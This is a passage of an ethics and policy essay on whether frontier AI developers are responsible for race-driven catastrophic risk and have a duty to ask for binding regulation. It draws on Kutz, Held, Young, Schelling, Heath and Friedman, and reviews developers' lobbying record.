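The most direct reason to hold a developer responsible is that it foreseeably increases the expected harm. The increase is what remains after subtracting the expected harm that rivals would add if the developer were gone. Suppose a developer's work carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. If it closed, rivals would hire its staff and serve its customers, and this extra work would add 0.9 percentage points to the risk they create. The developer then raises the total risk by 0.1 percentage points.

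If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, the developer's net contribution is 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million expected deaths. This is an average. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the developer's presence makes no difference, and in the other it leads to 8 billion deaths. If the catastrophe would kill only one person in a hundred, the expected toll is 80,000. These figures already exclude the 90% of the risk that rivals would create if the developer stepped aside. If rivals would replace 99% of the risk instead, the expected toll in the extinction case would still be 800,000. The developer is fully excused only if rivals would replace all of the risk.

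A developer that counts only the danger it adds beyond what its rivals would have created anyway has to count the benefits of its AI the same way. If rivals would have created most of the danger without it, they would probably also have found most of the cures for diseases that the developer might cite in its defense.

The size of the net effect also depends on what else the developer could have done. It could close, or it could stay in business and work more carefully. Even if rivals are ready to replace a company that closes, that doesn't excuse avoidable failures such as the Hugging Face incident.

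This ground is weak because the net figure is a small difference between two much larger guesses. If rivals would have added 1.1 points of risk instead of 0.9, the developer would be lowering the total risk and saving an expected 8 million lives. Nobody can estimate either number that precisely.

### Taking part in a joint wrong

Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000) offers a basis for holding people responsible even when they made no difference to the outcome. In Kutz's view, as Nefsky explains it, people act together when each intends to do their part in a shared project, and each is then answerable for what they do together. In one example, two friends go on a picnic, and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other fetches the drinks. The friend who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong but may still owe the gardener an apology, because the picnic was a joint project.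 A participant who can foresee that the project will hurt someone arguably has more to answer for.

This describes the people within a company well, since engineers, executives and investors all mean to help build the next model. It describes the relation between companies less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic are each trying to beat the other. Kutz calls harm "unstructured" when people cause it without a shared project, as they do with much environmental damage.

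Street racing falls somewhere in between. In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a verdict against both drivers in a street race, although only one had hit the victims' car. Joining the race was enough to make each driver liable for the crash. AI developers also compete knowing that their speed pushes others to go faster, but they never agreed to race, and most say they would prefer a slower pace. On Kutz's account, it is doubtful that they are taking part in a joint wrong, unless knowingly keeping a dangerous race going counts as joining it.

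Nefsky has a more basic doubt. She asks in what sense an act is part of the project if it cannot affect the outcome. Someone who turns the torturers' dial for $50, after making sure that one notch makes no difference, may intend only to earn $50. A developer could similarly say that it intends to make a profit or cure diseases. But it could not also say that its contribution makes no difference, because it is one of the few competitors that the others are trying to outrun.

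### A group that could have organized itself

Even if the developers have no joint project, they may be responsible for failing to start one. In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), Virginia Held imagines strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger attack another, though together they could easily stop the attack. Held argues that such a group can be responsible for not acting when any reasonable person would see what it should do. When the right action is not obvious, the group can still be responsible for not organizing itself to decide what to do.

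It isn't obvious which limit on AI would be best. Amodei wants a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor, while OpenAI wants thresholds based on how well a model predicts text. On Held's view, this disagreement does not excuse the developers, because they could set up a way to settle it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety, but they have not used it to agree on how fast to develop AI. Antitrust law partly excuses this, but not their failure to approach the government together.

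Critics of Held object that a crowd of strangers cannot have a duty, because it has no way of making decisions. Stephanie Collins avoids this problem in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013) by giving the duty to each individual, who must take steps toward forming a group that can act, while responding to what the others do. The harm must be serious, and the steps must have some prospect of working and not be too burdensome. For a developer, this could mean proposing terms to its rivals and answering their proposals. A developer that did so would have met its own duty even if the others refused, and those that refused would be to blame for the failure. The duty would lapse if the others were certain to refuse, but Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators suggests that refusal is not certain.

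Fairness becomes relevant once some developers have begun to hold back. Garrett Cullity, whose view Nefsky discusses, argues that it is unfair to excuse oneself from a shared obligation while others meet it. He accepts that this gives nobody a reason to go first. Nefsky adds that a person has no fair share of a task that he cannot help with. She imagines a man with the muscles of a two-year-old standing beside a group that is pushing a car uphill. If he pushes, the car goes no faster and the others have to push just as hard. A developer near the front of the race differs from this man because, when it refuses to slow down, everyone else loses more by slowing down.

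### Connection to an unjust process

Iris Marion Young wrote about harms that arise when many people follow accepted rules. Her best-known example is the sweatshop. Shoppers, retailers and factory owners each respond to prices and competition, and the workers end up exhausted and poor. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young argues that everyone who contributes to such a process shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility concerns what people should do from now on and does not imply that they are to blame. They can meet it only by acting with others. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to organize others.

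Frontier developers would bear a large share of the responsibility by these standards. They control the pace of research, profit from it, and already have staff who deal with governments. Young's approach also doesn't require calculating what would have happened without any one company. But it applies only if the process is unjust, which someone who regards the race as ordinary competition would dispute. The strongest reason to call it unjust is that the developers impose a risk of death on billions of people who have not agreed to it and have little say in it.

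Her approach also has two weaknesses. First, chipmakers, investors, paying customers and voters are connected to the race too, and when so many people are responsible, each can wait for the others to act. Second, Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to the book, objects to separating responsibility from blame. She argues that people who have a responsibility to change something but do nothing year after year eventually deserve blame.

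Young's point applies especially to AI developers, which cannot claim ignorance as a shopper who has never thought about where shirts come from might. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. He wrote that a good outcome probably requires "the whole industry taking meaningfully different actions" from its present course, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Young did not mean her approach to replace blame for people who knowingly do wrong, so a developer that can foresee the harm may be to blame for it as well as sharing responsibility.

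### Companies, executives and staff

All four grounds apply only if a company can be responsible for something. Peter French argues in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that it can, because a corporation's internal decision structure, which includes rules about who decides what, turns the acts of individuals into corporate decisions made for corporate reasons. Christian List and Philip Pettit add in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group's decision can differ from what most of its members would have decided.

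Suppose a board of three will release a model only if it is both safe to use and secure against theft. One director thinks it is both, another thinks it is safe but not secure, and the third thinks it is secure but not safe. If they vote on each condition separately, each passes two to one and the company releases the model, though two directors think it should not. Dividing the blame among the directors might leave some unassigned, since each voted honestly and two opposed the release. List and Pettit hold a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand the options and can control which one it takes. Frontier developers meet these conditions, since they write risk reports and decide when to train and release models.

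On List and Pettit's view, a group's responsibility is additional to that of its members, so blaming a company does not let its leaders hide behind it, as critics claim. Critics also object that only people can have intentions or feel guilt. Executives must use their authority to get the company to do what it should. Employees have less power and can usually argue more plausibly that someone else would do their work if they refused. Glover's side effects matter most for them. He notes that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have a large effect, while most people attract little attention. A well-known researcher therefore has more reason than a new recruit to object in public, though many recruits acting together, as in the employees' letter on pacing, can also have influence.

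### The comparison with carbon emitters

Philosophers have most often debated individual responsibility in connection with climate change. Nefsky notes that climate change seems just as bad if one driver stays off the road. A typical American emits about 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or one part in 2.7 billion of the world total of nearly 40 billion tonnes. Even contributions this small may do harm. John Nolt estimated in 2011 that the average American's lifetime emissions cause the serious suffering or death of one or two people.

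AI developers are in a different position from drivers. Perhaps half a dozen companies are at or near the frontier, so each accounts for a substantial part of the total. They employ many of the people who best understand the danger. They also watch one another closely, so a company that slows down can expect its rivals to notice, whereas a driver who sells her car doesn't lead strangers to sell theirs. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports Amodei's argument that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public. If one company can do that much harm, no frontier developer can dismiss its own conduct as negligible.

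In one respect, however, the driver has a weaker excuse for continuing than an AI developer does. Nobody else has to drive the miles that a person gives up, whereas a developer that withdraws leaves customers who still want AI and rivals eager to supply it. An oil company is a closer comparison, since competitors would replace some of the oil it stopped producing, though not all of it, because lower supply raises the price and people buy less. Whether rivals would also replace only part of what an AI developer supplied depends on how quickly they can obtain more chips and researchers.

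### When a careful developer replaces a careless one

A developer may go further and claim that the race would be more dangerous without its participation. Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job in a weapons laboratory. If he turns it down, a more zealous chemist will take it, so George would slow the research by accepting. Amodei similarly argues that Anthropic's careful approach could leave the world in less danger from AI than if the company had never existed. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His argument depends mainly on Anthropic's influence over its rivals, but he also wrote in his September essay that not building the technology might leave it to authoritarian powers.

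If the claim is true, the charge that the developer adds to the expected harm is wrong. Williams thought that George might rightly refuse, because what a person does matters as well as what happens. Some people will feel the same about a company that builds something it considers dangerous. But a developer that lowered the risk for every person would have a strong answer, because each person would have reason to want it in the race and it would be sacrificing no one for the benefit of others.

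To see whether it does lower the risk, suppose a careful developer's own work adds 1 percentage point. It takes business from careless rivals, which lowers their risk by 1.2 points, and its example leads them to adopt safer methods, which removes another 0.1. So far it has reduced the total by 0.3 points. But if its presence also makes rivals hurry, and this adds 0.4 points, the total is 0.1 points higher than it would be without the developer. The claim therefore needs evidence about four things:

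- **Its own safety.** Outsiders would have to compare developers using the same tests and the same definition of an incident. Published policies and good intentions are not enough.
- **Displacement.** The developer would have to show that its customers, chips and researchers would otherwise have gone to more careless companies. If it mostly attracts new customers and new investment, it is enlarging the industry.
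- **Acceleration.** Records of rivals' decisions could show whether they moved up training runs or releases in response to its models.
- **Influence.** Rivals would have to have adopted its safety practices because of it, and not because of public pressure or their own accidents.

Little of this evidence exists. The pauses of 2026 were too short to show where a careful developer's customers would go if it left permanently. Formal models do not settle the question either. In Gan's model, adding a developer usually makes the race more dangerous, but all the developers are equally careful, so none can reduce the danger by displacing a less careful one.

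A developer is also a poor judge of its own case. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over differences about safety. Each new company could sincerely believe it would be more careful than existing ones, and each became another competitor. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders argues that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". He adds that people with no conflict of interest should at least take part in the decision. In his view, those who have worked hard to build something and make it safe cannot be trusted to think critically about its dangers. His standard of evidence may be too strict for a company choosing between two dangerous options, since staying out could impose a risk too. But his point about conflicts of interest holds, and outside evaluators with enough access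 could collect some of the missing evidence.

Even a developer that does lower the total risk could have a duty to help organize the others, because the risk would fall further if they all slowed down. If it justifies racing by pointing to its rivals' carelessness, it implies that they endanger the public, which is a reason to want someone to restrain them.

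## The duty to ask for a law

A developer can have a reason to want a law that binds every developer without having a duty to ask for one. People often have good reason to ask for something but do no wrong by keeping quiet.

### Hockey helmets

In 1969 a blow from a hockey stick badly injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Professional players rarely wore helmets then. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) quotes a player who told Newsweek that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He said that if the league forced players to wear helmets, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Another player, Don Awrey, announced after seeing Green that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that he still played without one. Players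 almost always favored a helmet rule in secret ballots, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005).

An example with invented numbers shows why this is consistent. Suppose a helmet is worth 3 to a player in safety, but he loses 4 if he wears one against bareheaded opponents, because he sees and hears less than they do. If the others are bareheaded, he gets −1 with a helmet and 0 without. If the others wear helmets, he gets 3 with one and 4 without, because he now has the edge. He therefore plays bareheaded either way. But in a vote on a rule requiring helmets, he chooses between 3 with everyone in helmets and 0 with everyone bareheaded, so he votes for the rule.

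Schelling adds that a rule can change what a choice means to other people. Someone who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, investors might suspect that a developer that slows down alone has run into technical trouble, but they would have no reason to suspect this of one that is obeying a legal limit on the pace of development.

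In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) called the general remedy "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". In his main example, each herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the damage, so together they ruin the pasture. Hardin distrusted appeals to conscience because people who respond to them lose out to people who don't. He pointed out that society does not rely on such appeals to stop bank robbers, and he thought it should not rely on them to stop other abuses of what people share.

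Schelling and Hardin show that asking for a rule can be rational even for someone who would not follow it alone, but they do not show that anyone has a duty to ask. A hockey player who votes against helmets may be unwise, but he has not obviously wronged anybody. Schelling warns in a footnote that the people who want to discipline their own group may be racketeers enforcing a code of silence or conspirators organizing a monopoly. Hardin used his formula to argue for limits on how many children people could have. A group's wish to bind itself therefore does not give anyone a duty to support it without a further moral argument.

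The helmet case also differs from AI in who is at risk. Hockey players have a selfish reason to want a helmet rule because they risk mostly their own heads, whereas AI developers impose most of their risk on other people. If the race is profitable, only a moral duty would give developers a reason to ask for the law.

### From a sensible request to an obligation

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, asked whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. He considered a range of moral principles and found none that obliges individuals to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. A course outline of the paper notes that he allowed it might be morally better not to drive wastefully. But he thought only governments could prevent climate disaster, so the real obligation of individuals was to get governments to do it. He recommended enjoying the Sunday drive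 while working to make such drives illegal.

Sinnott-Armstrong's critics answer that one citizen's campaigning makes as little difference as one citizen's driving, so if insignificance excuses driving, it should also excuse not voting. This objection has little force against a frontier developer, whose chief executive can get a hearing from almost any legislator. But a company with that much influence is also large enough for its racing to matter. Sinnott-Armstrong's reasoning therefore supports a duty for developers to press for a law, but it doesn't excuse them for continuing to race.

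Elizabeth Cripps, a political philosopher, reaches a similar duty from the idea that polluters as a group ought to act. In a summary of her work for the University of Edinburgh, she asks what each person owes when the group fails to do so. She considers three answers:

- **Mimicking duties** are duties to do what a fair collective scheme would have required, such as cutting one's own emissions.
- **Promotional duties** are duties to try to bring about collective action.
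- **Direct duties** are duties to help victims or reduce the harm oneself.

A developer would be mimicking if it slowed to the pace a good law would set, promoting if it campaigned for that law, and acting directly if it paid for defenses against AI-run cyberattacks. Cripps concludes that polluters have "a stringent duty to organize", and in a later chapter rejects several arguments for prioritizing cuts to one's own carbon footprint.

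*Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms* (2024) uses this reasoning to argue for a different duty. If a person is responsible because she belongs to the group that does the harm, she should do everything she can to leave it, for example by cutting her emissions. A developer could leave the group only by giving up frontier work or making it safe. Cripps's supporters can reply that the harm would continue without the person who left. Whether that is true of a developer depends on how much of its work rivals would take over. This is uncertain enough that neither the duty to leave the group nor the duty to ask for a law can safely replace the other.

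John Rawls offers a broader basis in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He holds that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions and to help establish ones that don't yet exist, at least when this doesn't burden them too much. The duty applies to people regardless of what they have promised or caused, so a developer could have it while denying any responsibility for the race. It applies as long as the law would be just, asking for it would help and the burden would be bearable.

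The same duty falls on bakers and dentists, but AI developers can achieve more with the same time or money. A dentist might spend a year's income on a campaign and accomplish less than an AI executive could in an afternoon of testimony. A campaign would also be inexpensive by the developers' standards. Anthropic received roughly $79 billion from its stock-market listing in November 2026, so a $79 million campaign would use about a thousandth of the proceeds.

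The larger cost is the profit a developer would lose if the law passed, which counts only if the developer was entitled to it. Hardin describes a factory owner who believes he has a natural right to muddy the stream flowing past his door. A pollution law would cost him money, but mostly by ending something he should not have been doing. A developer that earned its profits by exposing other people to a risk of death they had not accepted has a similarly weak claim to those profits. A law that also banned harmless research would impose a more serious cost.

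Joseph Heath's market-failures approach, set out in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), applies specifically to business. Heath argues that society lets companies pursue profit at one another's expense because competition usually gives people more of what they want at a lower price. This works only if, among other conditions, companies pay for the damage they cause and customers know what they are buying. A company that profits because these conditions fail exploits the system without providing the benefit that justifies it. Heath therefore holds that companies should minimize externalities and not oppose regulation that corrects market failures.

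On this view, lobbying against a sound AI safety law is wrong even if it is legal and profitable. Heath's rule about regulation does not by itself oblige a company to ask for a law, since staying silent does not count as opposing one. His rule about externalities may require it to ask, because if competition prevents a developer from reducing the danger alone, a law may be the only means it has left.

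The strongest objection comes from the economic theory of the second best. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when a market has several flaws, correcting one can make the outcome worse. An expensive testing requirement, for example, might reduce accidents but also drive out every small company and leave a monopoly. Heath's approach therefore condemns opposition only to rules that would do good overall, and developers will disagree with their critics about which rules those are.

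### What a company owes its shareholders

Milton Friedman's 1970 essay in the New York Times Magazine, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, is the best-known case against duties of this kind. Friedman regarded an executive as the shareholders' employee, whose job is to make them as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. He argued that an executive who spends company money on a public cause is in effect taxing the shareholders and choosing how to spend the revenue, without having been elected.

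This is a reason not to spend company money on a campaign for an unprofitable law, but a weaker reason not to ask for such a law. Friedman thought public decisions belonged to elected governments, so he would have had more reason to object to an executive who set the pace of AI himself than to one who asked Congress to set it. He also accepted that executives could support causes with their own time and money. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). They could pay for a campaign themselves even if Friedman was right about the company's money.

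Friedman's view also assumes that shareholders want nothing from a company except profit. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that companies should serve their shareholders' welfare, which includes whatever else the shareholders care about. People who own AI stocks would be among the victims of an AI catastrophe, and those who also own shares across the rest of the stock market have a financial reason to fear one.

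Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors have more freedom than Friedman would allow. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk 2026) explains that such a company's board must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and its directors could cite that purpose in supporting a law that would reduce profits. But their legal duty is only to weigh these interests, and they could do so without calling for any law. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue a board for failing to strike the balance, so the public cannot enforce this duty.

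Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026 did not change this legal position, but it gave the people in charge more to lose. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, so a 10% fall in the price would cost them about $23 billion on paper. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if a safety decision hurt profits, the stock price would react and investors would have reason to press the company.

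Those investors cannot easily take control. The co-founders have 50.1% of the votes, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint four of the seven directors. But all seven co-founders, with a majority of the shareholder votes, can dissolve the trust. Tallarita sees a danger that founders and employees could unite against the trust in a dispute over a risky model.

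On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. The founders have majority control, so they can keep that promise and cannot plausibly blame shareholders for staying silent. The prospectus also warned investors that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society". People who bought shares after reading that have little ground to complain if Anthropic tells Congress the same thing.

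### What developers know and legislators don't

AI developers have a particular reason to speak up because they hold much of the evidence about AI's risks. They see how a model behaves before its release, what their monitoring misses and how quickly AI is speeding up their own research. Similarly, product liability law generally requires manufacturers to warn users of hidden dangers they know about. But an AI developer's products could also harm people who never use them, and often only a legislature can act on those people's behalf.

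Legislators also judge the danger partly by how AI developers behave. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a June 2025 account from an AI policy adviser, who described Congress as generally not believing companies that said they were working on superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares add that policymakers tend to expect engineers to solve the problem, while people in the industry expect regulators to. Neither group will act if each treats the other's calm as reassurance.

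Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. She expects a developer to call for a law 80% of the time if the danger is serious and 40% of the time if it isn't, because a call can also be good marketing. If the developer calls for a law, her estimate rises to 18%. If it says nothing, her estimate falls below 4%, so silence misleads her even though the developer hasn't lied.

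A statement that goes against the developer's own interests can persuade her more. Suppose the developer publishes embarrassing test results and names the point at which it would stop work. She expects it to do this half the time if the danger is serious and only 5% of the time if it isn't. Her estimate of the chance that the danger is serious then rises to 53%. Axios reported Hubinger's public admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. That admission is closer to this kind of statement than a general call for regulation is, because it makes his employer look unprepared.

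Even frank testimony may fail to persuade. After Amodei called for pacing in September, President Trump said that people were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. A developer can have a duty to give legislators the evidence they would need to believe it, but not a duty to be believed.

### How much the duty demands

A developer's response to a good bill could range from not opposing it to spending heavily to get it passed. The arguments differ in how much of this they support.

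| What the developer does | Arguments that support it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does not oppose sound rules | Heath most directly, and all the others | Deciding which rules are sound |
| Discloses evidence of danger | Special knowledge; Heath on what customers should know | Some findings would help attackers or rivals |
| States when it would stop | Special knowledge; Cripps, because others need to know in order to organize | Vague conditions that the developer interprets itself |
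| Calls publicly for a specific law | Sinnott-Armstrong, Cripps and Rawls | The developer may choose a law that suits it |
| Spends money and influence on that law | Cripps and Sinnott-Armstrong; Rawls while the cost is bearable | Company money can distort politics |

The case for not opposing sound rules is the strongest, because it holds even if developers share no responsibility for the race. The case for disclosure is nearly as strong, although a developer may have to give some findings to officials in confidence. A public report on how to make a model design a virus, for example, would help people do it.

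The duty to call for government intervention requires a developer at least to ask publicly for a specific law. A developer that says only that it "supports regulation" gives legislators nothing to vote on, and it can reject every actual bill as the wrong kind of regulation. Once it has endorsed particular terms, anyone can compare its lobbying with those terms.

How much the developer must spend is harder to settle. A company with a stringent duty to organize cannot fulfill it with one essay if it already employs lobbyists for less important goals. But voters have reason to worry when a company worth more than $1 trillion pays to shape the law that will govern it. The company could address much of this concern by exerting its influence through testimony, data and staff time for legislators, and by disclosing what it spends. A reasonable minimum is for the company to work as hard for the safety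 law as for favorable rules on taxes or data centers.

### A pause that binds everyone

Some developers have said when they would stop, though rarely in terms that an outsider could check. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, quoting their companies' promises. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Meta had said in 2025 that it would stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that the company could not mitigate. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" at a critical level of capability until it had strong safeguards, which left OpenAI to decide which safeguards were strong enough. Sanders said that the moment had come and asked them to pause. OpenAI had just invoked its critical threshold for Astra. It locked down the model and added precautions, but Mowshowitz saw no interest in an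 extended pause.

Mowshowitz asked Amodei a question, borrowed from the writer Scott Alexander, about a pause that included everyone. Answering it would be a different kind of statement. Amodei's November essay had given three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. A pause that bound everyone would remove only the first reason.

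What Congress should do depends on why Amodei objects to a pause. If he objects only because China might continue, Congress should learn how to verify that China has stopped. If he would refuse a worldwide pause even with perfect verification, the obstacle is his confidence that Anthropic can build AI safely, and Congress should ask him to justify that confidence. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would refuse. He has promised to stop if he loses that confidence, but Amodei has not said what evidence would make him lose it.

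A useful answer would name the measurements that matter, who takes them, what happens when a model exceeds the limit, and which countries and companies would have to join. Even a detailed promise might be hard to carry out. Geoffrey Irving (2026) points out in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company which promises to pause if others do must later act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. Stating the condition publicly helps, because regulators and rivals could then say whether the developer had met it.

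### Whether asking excuses racing

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, observes that no law explicitly forbids a company from letting AI improve itself indefinitely. Some people think a developer may keep racing while there is no law, as long as it sincerely works for one. A hockey player can consistently vote for a helmet rule while playing without a helmet. And if a developer stopped, it might lose its lead, and policymakers in Washington might stop listening to it. Amodei describes Anthropic's course as "a middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly.

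Scott Alexander defends a version of this view, which Mowshowitz criticizes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. SURA is Alexander's abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander wants a worldwide pause but thinks it probably won't happen. He argues that without one, the world will depend on companies that take alignment seriously, and a campaign that persuades only those companies to stop will leave AI development to the others.

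Jacob Coxon rejected this reasoning when he resigned from Anthropic, writing that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His choice reflects a common moral view that someone who endangers other people should stop, and that asking the authorities to forbid the activity does not make it acceptable in the meantime. A drunk driver who campaigns for stricter drunk-driving laws still endangers people by driving drunk. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic, which he believes is trying its best.

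In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the race to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver needs to stop the car. He first understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. After Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period, he changed the 50 to 85. Assuming for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude remain once self-improvement takes off, he calculates that the waiting periods would add up to at most 84 days.

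A developer that stays in the race for the sake of its influence has to show that the influence depends on staying. Suppose its work adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and a law would remove 10 points. Each percentage point the developer adds to the law's chance of passing then removes 0.1 points of risk, so staying reduces the total risk only if it raises that chance by over one point more than the developer could after stopping. A company at the frontier has current evidence and powerful contacts, which might easily make that much difference. But stopping would also make its warnings more credible, because it would be giving up revenue.

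Irving proposes that a leading company pause its capabilities research instead of either racing or leaving for good. It would move those researchers to alignment and products, and resume if no rival followed. This would test whether others were willing to stop, and would delay the company only temporarily. In August, Irving had argued that the danger was already great enough for a company to rationally stop alone, since each company that stopped would make it easier for the next. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, though he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

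A call for a law can therefore excuse only some conduct. It most plausibly excuses keeping up a pace that the developer cannot reduce without handing the lead to someone more careless. It does not excuse poor monitoring, badly secured tests or a refusal to take short pauses, because the developer could fix these today. The excuse also gets weaker as the danger gets closer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. If governments are that slow, a developer that waits for them may race through the period in which the law was supposed to restrain it.

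### The charge of hypocrisy

The philosopher G. A. Cohen put a question to wealthy people on the political left in the title of his book *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). They believed society should be more equal, yet they kept money they could have given away. One common answer was that equality is the government's job and that a single donation does very little to reduce inequality. But even if a gift leaves the structure of society unchanged, it can greatly help the person who receives it.

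Thomas Nagel had offered these people a better defense in 1975. He argued that it can be right to tax people to help the poor, but unreasonable to insist that they give as much voluntarily when there is no such tax. A tax spares each person the effort of deciding to give and puts the same burden on others in the same position. A developer could likewise say that it would gladly accept a speed limit but should not have to slow down alone.

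Nagel's defense fits the rich egalitarian better than the developer, because the egalitarian who keeps her money is failing to help, while the developer is creating a danger. Endangering others generally requires a stronger justification than declining to make a sacrifice for them.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei asked for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. In a follow-up newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Amodei was very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Altman did delay OpenAI's listing, telling Fortune that it would be an ill-advised moment to go public given "everything happening with safety". Karpf's comparison is awkward for Anthropic, but a listing is not itself a safety failure. His criticism is stronger if the money raised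 speeds up the race or the share price makes the company slower to stop.

If Amodei were being hypocritical, that would not make a speed limit a bad idea, and legislators could still judge the proposal on its merits. His hypocrisy would weaken his testimony, though, because people reasonably look at what a witness does when they can't check what he knows. It would also be unfair to any rival that had already slowed down in response to his call.

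A sincere developer caught in a prisoner's dilemma would race while asking for a law, so doing both does not prove hypocrisy. Better evidence would be that a developer fought the bill it claimed to want, or refused a limit even after its rivals had accepted it. A sincere developer could make its sincerity easy to test by publishing the limit it wants, agreeing to obey it from the day its main rivals are bound by it, and opening its lobbying records so that anyone can compare them with its public position.

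## What developers have asked for and what they have lobbied for

Since 2023, Anthropic's conduct has matched its public requests for regulation fairly closely. OpenAI has often asked for strong rules in general while resisting specific ones.

### Early calls and SB 1047

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models and revoke the license of any company that broke safety standards. Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy them. It also suggested that the leading developers could agree to cap how much frontier capability grows each year. OpenAI wanted weaker models to stay free of licenses and audits.

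At the end of that month, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not call for any law.

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that rules for frontier AI were a federal matter. Anthropic asked for changes. After Wiener made several of them, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. Elon Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September.

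A company can consistently want a federal agency and oppose a state bill, so OpenAI's position was not necessarily insincere. But Congress was not close to creating such an agency, so the likely alternative to SB 1047 was no law of that kind. Altman later moved away from his own request, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing powerful AI.

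### The fight over preemption

From 2025, the main dispute was over preemption, in which a federal law prevents states from making or enforcing their own rules on the same matter. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed regulatory relief for companies that collaborated with the federal government, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). It mainly sought relief from state AI bills.

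Republicans in Congress then tried to use Trump's tax bill to ban state AI regulation for 10 years. Amodei called this "far too blunt an instrument" in a New York Times opinion piece and asked for a national transparency standard instead, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He wrote that the leading developers already published their safety policies voluntarily, but might have less reason to continue as their models became more powerful.

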